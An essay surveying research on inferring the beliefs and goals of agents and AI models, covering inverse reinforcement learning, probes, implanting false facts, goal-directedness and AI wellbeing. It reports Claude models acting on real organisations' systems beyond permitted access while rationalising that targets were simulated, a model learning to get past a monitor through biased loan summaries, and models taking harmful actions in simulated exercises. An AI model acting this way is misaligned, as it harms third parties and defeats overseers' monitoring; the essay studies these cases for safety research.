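Suppose the shortest program for any pair of planner and reward function that fits Ines's policy is 1,000 bits long. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, which might take 20 bits, gives a program for the policy itself. With perhaps another 20 bits, we can specify a planner that outputs this policy whatever the rewards are, and set the rewards to zero. The program for this pair is at most about 1,040 bits long, so it is at most about 40 bits longer than the shortest. To construct the perverse pair, we only need to put a minus sign in front of both the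 rational planner and Ines's ordinary goals, so it is almost exactly as simple as the original pair.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the correct pair is written as "0" and all the others are extremely long. The result holds for languages in which the added instructions are short, as they should be in any ordinary language.

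Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair we would consider correct is much more complicated than the simplest ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers, though irrelevant, changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of a shopper would have to specify how much of each price she would pay reflects her desire for the item and how much reflects the irrelevant number, and do the same for hundreds of other biases. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and the same person may answer differently if the questions come in a different order.

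This argument is less secure than the rest, and its conclusion is offered only as a conjecture. A human policy covers an enormous number of situations, so the shortest way to write it down might be to state the person's real goals and biases and let a program calculate what she would do. The correct pair would then be about as simple as the fixed planner, because the program for the fixed planner would contain it. But preferring simpler hypotheses would still give us no strong reason to choose the correct pair over the fixed planner, and no reason at all to choose it over its perverse twin.

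The fixed planner is the mathematical counterpart of the dormitive virtue. With it, we can explain why Ines took the bus only by saying that the day was wet and she takes the bus on wet days. Her goals play no part in this explanation, so we can change them at will. We do no better with a rational planner if we define the rewards as 1 for whatever Ines does and 0 for anything else. That amounts to saying that she took the bus because she wanted to. Someone who has watched her for only ten mornings can't use either pair to predict what she will do if the fare triples, unless he has another way to work out her policy. But if he thinks that staying dry is worth 2 to her and that each fare now costs her 3, he will predict that she walks in the rain.

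### Perfect rationality and strange beliefs

Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner vary and assume that Ines understands her surroundings. If we require agents to be rational, the difficulty comes from their beliefs instead. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) treat a system as if it were trying to maximise its probability of achieving some goal at least once. They then ask which goals and beliefs would make its behaviour optimal.

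They prove that every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, although it may be a trivial one. If a system always does the same thing in the same circumstances, there is even an interpretation on which its behaviour is the only rational one. For example, if a thermostat switches the heating on at 18 degrees, we can say it believes that it must do so at exactly that temperature or lose all chance of success for ever. Given that belief, its behaviour is rational.

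So we can't tell whether something is an agent just by asking whether some goal and set of beliefs would make sense of what it does. McGregor and colleagues suspect that an attribution like the one to the thermostat is rarely if ever useful, but they say their framework does not yet provide a way to rank attributions. Bennett's rule that beliefs must depend on what an agent can sense would exclude the attribution to the thermostat, since a thermostat has sensed nothing that could have given it such a belief.

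### What narrows the possibilities

Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often but not always. In the standard version, the probability of an act is proportional to *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power of its value. On a wet day the bus is worth 1 to Ines and walking is worth 0, so she takes the bus with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or about 73%. This assumption excludes the perverse planner, which chooses the worst acts most often.

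A program that treats all mistakes as random works badly when people make the same mistake again and again. Suppose a man wants to give up smoking but lights a cigarette at nearly every party. After observing him at 50 parties, the program will infer that he would rather smoke than not. Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, let a program infer an agent's preferences together with its biases, including a tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. If the smoker also leaves his cigarettes at home on purpose, a program that allows for this bias can explain both behaviors, because he wants to stop but gives in when someone offers him a cigarette.

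Such a program succeeds because its designers gave it a short list of possible biases. If the list included a bias that reversed the man's goals, the program could explain his behaviour equally well as that of someone who wants to go on smoking and is bad at it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the restrictions we need "normative assumptions", because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since we often agree about what someone wants and when he is being irrational. They also think we can't have learned them from observation alone.

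This is right if "observation" means observing an agent's policy. But their theorem does not imply that all assumptions are equally good, and we can support some of them with evidence other than the choices we are trying to interpret. For example, a fixed planner perfectly fits the behavior of the rats that pressed a lever less after sucrose pellets had made them ill. But the illness and the uneaten pellets were evidence, independent of the pressing, that the rats had come to dislike the pellets.

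The perverse planner is harder to rule out from an agent's choices, but other signs of desire count against it. Ines is relieved when the bus comes and cross when a lorry soaks her. If she wanted to get wet, we would expect the reverse. Someone could reply that her feelings are perverse too, so that she feels relief at what she least wants. But if the state they call "wanting to get wet" makes her avoid water, dread it and feel miserable when it reaches her, they have only swapped the words "desire" and "aversion". With an AI system, we may have no such feelings to go by, but we can look for evidence inside the system as well as in what it does.

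Evolution gives only limited help in working out people's specific goals. Some researchers treat human biases as the best use a limited brain could make of its time in our ancestors' environment. If so, we could infer people's goals from their biases. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be extremely difficult in practice. It also assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution favors, which they certainly don't, since a couple who use contraception are not failing to get what they want.

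### How far behaviour limits belief

If we know what an agent wants and that it chooses rationally, we can infer something about its beliefs from its behaviour, and we can calculate how much. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI system that has correctly learned what each of its decisions leads to in its training environment. They ask what we can predict about its decisions in a new environment.

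In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. It trained on five equally common types of patient, but neither the AI nor we can tell which type a patient is. Only types 1 and 4 have a certain blood pressure. Treatment A works for types 3 and 4, and treatment B works for types 1, 2 and 4, so the AI does best by choosing B. We now want to use it for patients who take a second drug, which gives everyone the blood pressure of types 1 and 4. Which treatment will the AI think is better?

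B works for both types that already had this blood pressure, and A works for only one of them. That gives B an advantage of 1/5. The other three types never had this blood pressure during training, so the AI's experience doesn't show how the treatments would affect them. If B would work for all three and A for none, B's advantage grows by 3/5, and if the reverse is true, it shrinks by 3/5. So the AI may think that B's success rate is anywhere from 4/5 higher than A's to 2/5 lower. Bellot, Richens and Everitt describe two models of the disease that an AI could have learned from the same training. In one, B would work for four patients in five and A for one, while in the other, A would work for four and B for two. We can't tell which model the AI has learned, so we can't predict what it will choose.

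We can sometimes predict the AI's choice. Suppose four of the five types had already had this blood pressure during training, and that B worked for all four and A for only one. B's advantage would then be 3/5, and the fifth type could raise or lower it by at most 1/5, so the AI would certainly prefer B. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision if the new environment fixes some feature at a known value, as the second drug does. They also prove that we can rule out nothing if the AI knows only that some feature will change and we have no further information about how.

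These limits on the AI's beliefs depend on our knowing its goal. If it might instead be pursuing some substitute for the patients' health, and we know nothing about how the two are related, we can't use its behaviour in training to predict what it will choose for the new patients. If we know that the substitute is met at least 90% of the time when a patient gets well, we can infer that B's success rate, as the AI judges it by its own goal, is at most 0.64 lower than A's. The limit is 0.4 when we know that its goal is the patients' health.

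Some of an AI's beliefs are even harder to infer. Suppose we want to know whether it thinks a patient would have done equally well had she belonged to a different ethnic group, with everything that would have followed from that. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with this belief, so we could never show from the AI's decisions alone that it believed otherwise.

### Learning from the true answers

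A newer system appears to do what these results rule out. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a neural network to infer what simulated pedestrians believe and want from the routes they take. The simulated town has 24 places to visit, in six categories. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences among these places and a belief about which of them are open. All the places are in fact open, so a pedestrian can be wrong only by believing that a place is closed.

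The network receives ten of a pedestrian's past trips, five recent ones and the start of the current one. Its main clue to a false belief is a change in habits. If a pedestrian used to go to a café but has lately stopped, he may think it has closed. The network estimates his preferences and beliefs separately and uses both to predict where he is going. The researchers can then alter one estimate and see how the prediction changes. When they changed his estimated preferences to favour a different kind of place, the predictions shifted towards places of that kind. When they marked a place as closed in his estimated beliefs, the network predicted he was less likely to go there, although the effect was not simple.

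The network could learn to do this because, during training, the simulator supplied each pedestrian's actual preferences, beliefs and destination along with his route. Doering and colleagues say they do not claim that anyone could identify these states from behaviour alone. Their simulated town also removes an ambiguity that we face with real people. A man who stops going to a café may think it has closed, or he may no longer like its coffee. The simulated pedestrians' tastes never change, so the second explanation is always false for them.

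Researchers have no record of what real pedestrians believe and want. They could stop some pedestrians, ask whether they think the café is open and how much they like it, and compare the replies with what the network infers from their routes. The replies might sometimes be wrong, but they would be evidence independent of the routes.

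## Finding the beliefs and goals of AI models

To learn whether a pedestrian thinks a café is open, we can ask him, and he usually has no reason to mislead us. We can also question an AI language model, and many models write out their reasoning before they act. But in 2026 the AI company Anthropic found that it still could not easily tell what its own models had believed.

### Did the models think it was a simulation?

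Anthropic gave several of its Claude models cybersecurity exercises in which a model tries to extract hidden information from a practice computer. The instructions said that the setting was simulated and had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and in four incidents a model acted on the systems of real organisations. Anthropic reported three of these in July 2026 and suggested that the models had believed their targets were part of the simulation, since they kept saying so in their written reasoning. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation because the explanation had relied too heavily on the models' own statements.

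A model that believed it was in a simulation might have stopped if it had known the truth, while one that didn't care whether its targets were real would have carried on. Both would have behaved the same way during the incidents, so Anthropic needed other evidence. It examined three of the incidents closely, and the most worrying one involved a model called Claude Mythos 5.

To check whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs that a system was real, the researchers took the results it had received during the incident and showed them one at a time, without the surrounding text, to other copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly said this about only 1% of them during the incident. The model was therefore able to read the evidence correctly, but it doesn't follow that it had secretly done so at the time. If it was already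 convinced that the systems weren't real, it may have misread evidence that it would otherwise have understood.

In another experiment, the researchers changed what the model had reason to believe and watched what it did, much as psychologists had done with rats. They went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, edited the preceding text, and ran the model many times from there. In about 11% of the runs without edits, it wrote that its target might be real. When the researchers added signs that the target was real, it wrote this in 88% of runs. But it went ahead with the plan in about 45% of runs either way. This suggests that its reason for going ahead was not a belief that the target was simulated.

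The model behaved very differently when, in a further edit, the researchers added a line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet. It never went ahead by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A model with no concern about real harm would have ignored that line too.

The two results are easier to reconcile if we think in terms of credences. Suppose that finishing the exercise has a utility of 1 for the model and harming a real organisation has a utility of −5. The model will then continue as long as its credence that the target is real is below 0.2. Signs that raise this credence from 0.02 to 0.15 may affect what it writes, but it will still continue. A plain statement that the target is real, which raises the credence to 0.95, will make it stop. On this account, Mythos 5 cared about real harm, but far too little.

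Some of its answers don't fit even this account. When the researchers asked for the probability that the target was real, the model said 5%. They asked why it was continuing, and it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%, although the question had given it no new evidence. When it admitted that its actions might do harm and the researchers asked why it was going on, it retreated 56% of the time to saying that everything was certainly simulated, and it stopped or limited what it was doing only 7% of the time. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when the researchers described its answer as a private note.

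So Mythos 5's stated beliefs seem to have depended partly on what it was already doing. Anthropic concluded that its reasoning was biased and that it was also reckless, so neither of the two simple explanations is quite right. Tests of beliefs and desires work by changing one and holding the other fixed, which is hard to do if a model's beliefs shift to suit its goals.

Part of the explanation may involve neither belief nor desire. When researchers reminded the model which systems it was allowed to access, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more steps after the reminder. Anthropic calls this momentum, and it resembles the habit a rat forms after pressing a lever many times.

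The evidence about Claude Opus 4.7 was clearer. This model wrote that its target was a real company, and it engaged with the company's site about two thirds of the time, whether or not it was given more evidence that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a stronger note from the person in charge reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have acted on a belief that it had permission, which it had hardly tried to check. In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When the researchers reran it from that point, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped if they replaced the name with an invented one, and it always stopped if they added a statement to its reasoning that the company was real.

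### Why animals are easier

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why we often can't work out what a language model believes and wants from what it does. If we know two of the three things an agent believes, wants and does, we can often work out the third. We can usually assume that animals want to feed, flee, fight or mate, so we can infer their beliefs from their actions. We have no such list of goals for language models. Dennett's principle that a creature has the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs, doesn't help with a system that has none. Watching more behaviour isn't enough to solve the problem either, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour is compatible with any goal.

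Smith and his co-authors at Google DeepMind are concerned with the practical problem of building a detector for AI deception. They define deception as trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something. To test a detector, we need examples that we already know to be deceptive or honest, and to label those examples we need to know what the model believed and wanted.

The difficulty arises even with animals. A stick insect misleads birds but isn't trying to. A dog that whines at the door and then runs out to play may want its owner to think that it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it goes on whining in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably only learned that whining opens the door.

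The paper describes a similar case in which researchers trained a language model to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which then decided who got a loan. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language. Its summaries would look the same whether it was planning to get past the monitor or had picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people, without any idea why this earned a reward.

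Role-play also makes it harder to tell what a model believes. In one honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who is guarding documents under the White House and has reason to hide a security incident. The President then asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it wrote the scene like a novelist, describing the agent's ramrod posture and the adrenaline in his veins. The test counts this as a lie, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was talking to a president. If Gemini was writing a character who lies, as an author might, it wasn't lying itself.

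In another experiment, the instructions said that Gemini was Qwen, a model made by a different company. It was very hard to get Gemini to admit to being Gemini, whereas after the White House scene it nearly always did so when asked to stop role-playing. It also didn't hold on to the new identity in the same way when the instructions said "pretend you are Qwen". If Gemini had only been following instructions, it should have kept up the act in both cases. Smith and colleagues conclude that the instructions probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so that it was being honest when it falsely claimed to be Qwen.

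One sentence can't usually make a person forget who they are, so people's beliefs are much easier to track from one conversation to the next than a model's. We can also compare what people say with what they do. If a man says that the ice is safe and then walks round the pond, we have good evidence of what he really thinks. If a model only converses, we can only compare its statements with each other. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act. The Anthropic incidents support this, since the most telling evidence about Mythos 5 was that its statements changed when its actions did not.

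Models are easier to study than animals in some ways. Researchers can return a language model to the moment before it made a choice, change one of its memories and let it choose again a hundred times, which nobody can do with a rat that has pressed a lever. They can also record everything that goes on inside the model.

### Probes, and when to call what they find a belief

Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity with a tool that translates it into English. In 44 of the 234 steps where the model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, the tool's output indicated that they were real. But the tool sometimes makes things up, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

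Researchers more often use a probe, a small classifier separate from the model. As a language model processes a sentence, it turns the words into long lists of numbers and transforms these repeatedly before producing its answer. The probe receives some of these numbers, but not the sentence, and classifies the sentence as true or false. Suppose there were only two numbers, *x* and *y*. After training on a few hundred sentences that people have labelled true or false, the probe might compute 2*x* − *y* and output "true" whenever the result is above zero. If it then classifies new sentences accurately, the numbers contain some information that correlates with truth.

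That alone doesn't show that the model has beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) proposes four standards for belief, each of which a model's internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy.** The probe's answers should mostly be right where we expect the model to know the truth. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it does so well, and mostly false beliefs would not explain that. But we can only check accuracy on settled questions, where the truth coincides with other things the probe might be tracking, such as what most people in the West accept. One well-known probe was over 80% accurate on common facts stated without the word "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance.

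**Coherence.** If the probe gives a probability of 0.9 to "Paris is in France", it should give about 0.1 to "Paris is not in France". It should also give the same answer when we reword a sentence. We can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but the probabilities the probe gives to "odd" and "even" should add up to 1. Coherence is not enough either, because a probe that tracked what is true in a consistent work of fiction would also be coherent.

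**Uniformity.** The same method of reading the numbers should work for cities, arithmetic and job applicants. Otherwise we couldn't rely on a probe when we don't already know what the model thinks. There is some evidence that current models fall short, since the combination of numbers that distinguishes true from false sentences can differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this standard is partly for our convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but we would have trouble finding them.

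The model should **use** the information when it decides what to write. To test this, we can change the information and see whether the answer changes. For example, if a model is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain and chooses the umbrella, we can alter its internal numbers so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the information we changed.

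The last standard, use, matters most for explaining action. A model could contain accurate, coherent and uniform information about umbrellas without that information ever affecting what it does. But use is the hardest standard to check, because how an agent acts on a belief depends on its goals. A model with the goal of keeping us dry and a model with the goal of getting us wet would both rely on the belief that umbrellas keep rain off, but they would act on it differently.

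Herrmann and Levinstein turn to probes because the usual ways of measuring a person's credences don't work on models. We can't pay a model for winning a bet, and it may not care about money. But probes for truth give us no information about what a model wants.

### Teaching a model something false

Researchers who give a model a false belief know a good deal about the belief's history that doesn't depend on the behaviour they want to explain. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in a large language model. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared three methods: stating the fact in the model's instructions, directly editing the parts of the model that seem to store the fact, and training the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents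 written as if the fact were true.

They then tested how widely the model applied the false fact. They asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. The safety and maintenance questions didn't mention baking temperatures, but hotter ovens burn people more badly and wear out sooner. To test whether the model would keep the belief, they warned it that it had just learned something false and told it to answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the belief for four turns.

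Models that had learned the fact from documents generally used it in all these tasks and held on to it when challenged, sometimes trying to persuade their opponent. Models that had only read the fact in their instructions also used it but often gave it up under pressure. Direct editing worked badly throughout. In the oven task, as in the belief test on rats, the job stayed the same while the information changed, and the model's work changed with the information.

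Even training on documents was less successful with absurd claims. One model was taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to an eighth rather than a quarter. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the mistakes in a passage that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. It seems wrong to say simply that the model believed the law or that it didn't. Similarly, a man may say that he knows flying is safe and still grip the armrests, and it is more informative to describe when he does each than to insist on one answer about what he believes.

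Slocum and colleagues also used ordinary truth probes, which mostly classified the implanted facts as true. In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained a probe to tell false from true, whether or not a fact was implanted. This probe identified most of the false ones, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. But the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that rather than disbelief.

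Training a new model for every false fact is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe whatever was in a marked part of its instructions. They trained it on documents about many different false facts, with the relevant fact placed before each document, and tested it on facts it had never seen. They counted an answer as a success if the model treated the fact as true and did not say that it came from the instructions. The success rate on simple questions was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. When a user insisted that the model was wrong, it abandoned the false fact more easily than a model trained on a single fact did.

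Part of this improvement may not reflect a change in belief. Before training, when the model agreed with a fact, it almost always said where the fact had come from. Someone who says "according to the timetable, the train leaves at 9:15" may be sure that it does. So a low score could mean the model distrusted the fact, or only that it cited the source.

This matters more for a later stage of the study, in which Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for using the fact without naming the source. Its scores rose, but they warn that training a model on a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust, just as a student who has practised sounding confident will sound confident whether or not he knows the answer. So they also searched the model's internal activity for traces of words like "false" and "wrong". These were common when the original model read a false fact, but in the trained models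 they were about as rare for false facts as for true ones. This is better evidence than the scores, because they had rewarded the model's behaviour but had not trained it to avoid these traces.

Smith and colleagues had hoped to get around their problem by implanting beliefs, but decided that this would not work by itself. After the training, we still have to find out whether the model has the belief, using the same methods as for any other model.

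### Judging moves by the model's own map

A model that fails at a task may lack the goal, or it may be pursuing the goal with a mistaken idea of its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two causes of failure. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text picture of a maze and asked it to reach a marked square, one move at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and some had many more walls than others.

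Arghal and colleagues first looked only at the model's behaviour. It chose the best move less often in mazes that were larger or had more walls, as we would expect of an agent trying to reach the finish but finding some mazes hard. It did no better or worse when they rotated a maze, reflected it, or swapped the start and the finish. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key first. But when they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. We could say that it wanted the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from its training data that keys help in games, and that this association interfered with the goal it had been given.

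Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe to predict what was in each square of the maze from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about roughly 70% of squares. It usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was often wrong about walls. They treated the resulting map as what the model believed, and calculated which moves would be best if the map were accurate. If the map shows the goal to the left when it is really to the right, a move to the left is sensible given the map, even though it is a mistake in the maze.

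On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were best according to its own map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right according to the map, so many failures could have come from an inaccurate map rather than from not pursuing the goal.

We should be cautious about this, because the model can make only four moves, and in an open maze two of them are often equally good, so some wrong moves will match the map by luck. The real maze also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the map did, which is surprising if the map guided them. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the map is blurred, and that forcing it to show the goal in a single square loses information. When they allowed several possible squares for the goal and for the model's own position, the map fitted more of the moves than the real maze did. But this improvement may be partly luck, because any move is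 more likely to lead towards one of ten squares than towards a single square.

The map also may not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. When Arghal and colleagues altered the internal activity at a single layer, in the places where they had decoded the map, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, and in other places. So the model contains something like a map, but we don't yet know that it uses the map to choose its moves.

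In this study, the researchers had put the goal in the instructions, so it was never in much doubt. They showed how to judge whether a model is pursuing a goal we already have in mind, but finding a goal nobody has thought of is much harder.

### Are goals in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that we can't measure goal-directedness objectively. They think such a measurement shows how well some formal model of an agent fits a system, not whether the system has a goal. Their main target is a definition on which an agent is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it pursues that goal as well as possible. The standard example is a mouse in a maze, whose movements we predict by assuming that it is trying to reach some cheese.

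If there is no cheese in the maze, no route is better than any other, so we can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is wandering. This is a problem with the maze we chose, and we can fix it by putting the cheese back.

A more serious objection is that goals can be more or less specific. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or just to stop being hungry. It may want the cheese now or be happy to save it for later. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that we can separate all these goals in general, but we can separate some of them. If we swap the cheddar for mozzarella and the mouse runs just as fast, it probably wasn't after cheddar in particular. If we feed it bread beforehand and it stays put, it probably just wanted to stop being hungry. We will run out of tests eventually, but it can still be a fact that the mouse was after food and not trying to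 get out of the maze, just as Everest is higher than K2 even though there is no exact point where a mountain begins.

They also consider two mice who compete for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects of it, and the calculations soon become too long for any computer. This is a good reason not to use a definition that requires us to calculate the best behaviour, but it doesn't show that the mice have no goals. If we saw them fighting over the cheese, we would have little doubt about what they wanted.

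Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside an agent may not help us find its goals, because different systems can pursue the same goal in completely different ways. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But two networks can do exactly the same thing with their parts in a different order, which makes it hard to identify the task from the raw settings. We could probably tell which task a network had learned by giving it a few examples of each and seeing which it got right. The experiment therefore counts against one way of looking for goals inside a system, but gives us no reason to think there were none to find.

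Rajcic and Søgaard are more convincing when they say that these measures, which they accept can be useful, depend on assumptions that researchers should state openly. They also point out that on Dennett's view several descriptions of an agent could be equally good, though his view doesn't make every description equally good. The claim that GPT-OSS-20B was heading for the marked square implied that it would do just as well in a rotated maze, which anyone could check and which could have turned out to be false.

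Rajcic and Søgaard would test AI systems by watching what they do in realistic simulations, rather than by measuring their goals. Anthropic tried something like this after its incidents. Its newest models took seriously harmful actions in about a third of the simulated exercises, but only after correctly saying that their surroundings were simulated. To know whether they would do the same to a real organisation, we would have to know what they believed and cared about, which the simulations were supposed to make unnecessary.

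### Could an AI system have wellbeing?

We may need to know about AI systems' beliefs and desires to decide how to treat them, as well as to predict what they will do. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) argues that some existing systems have beliefs and desires, and that things may therefore go well or badly for them.

They focus mainly on language agents, which combine a language model with a store of written memories, goals and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each resident is a language agent. One agent's description gave it the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked them what they would like to do there, and worked their suggestions into its plans.

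If beliefs and desires are dispositions to act, the agent seems to have both, since it tends to act in ways that would bring the party about if its beliefs were true. It also seems to have both on Davidson and Dennett's view that an agent has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour, because it would be hard to explain all those conversations without a desire for the party to happen. We even have evidence apart from its behaviour, since we can read the goal in its memory.

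The goal of having a party shapes the agent's plans over a whole day, and if we replaced it with a wish for a quiet evening, we would expect the invitations to stop. This makes it reasonable to attribute the desire to the agent as a whole, even if the language model inside it has no interest in parties. A sceptic could say that the language model is only writing a story about someone who wants a party, as Gemini seemed to be doing with the secret service agent, but here the goal affects what the agent does as well as what it says.

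The step from desire to wellbeing relies on a theory of what makes a life go well. On one leading theory, a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the desires of whoever is living it. If the agent has desires and this theory is right, it would be good for the agent if the party went ahead and bad for it if nobody came. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think our uncertainty about whether AI systems have wellbeing is already a reason to reconsider how we treat them, though they don't claim to have proved that any system has it.

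The main objection is that nothing can be good or bad for a being that has no conscious experience. Such a being won't enjoy a party it hosts or feel let down when nobody comes, so it is hard to see why an empty room would be bad for it. Some philosophers would add that it doesn't fully have desires either, because wanting something involves being disposed to feel pleased when one gets it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject both claims. They say that a person could act purely from duty and take no pleasure in it, and that we could find out what intelligent aliens believed and wanted while still unsure whether they were conscious.

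They are probably right about the aliens, but this doesn't answer the objection about wellbeing. If we could know all about the aliens' desires and still not know whether they were conscious, then learning what an agent wants does not tell us whether it is conscious. If someone switched off Smallville on the morning of the party, we could be certain that the agent had wanted the party to happen and still not know whether anything bad had happened to anyone.
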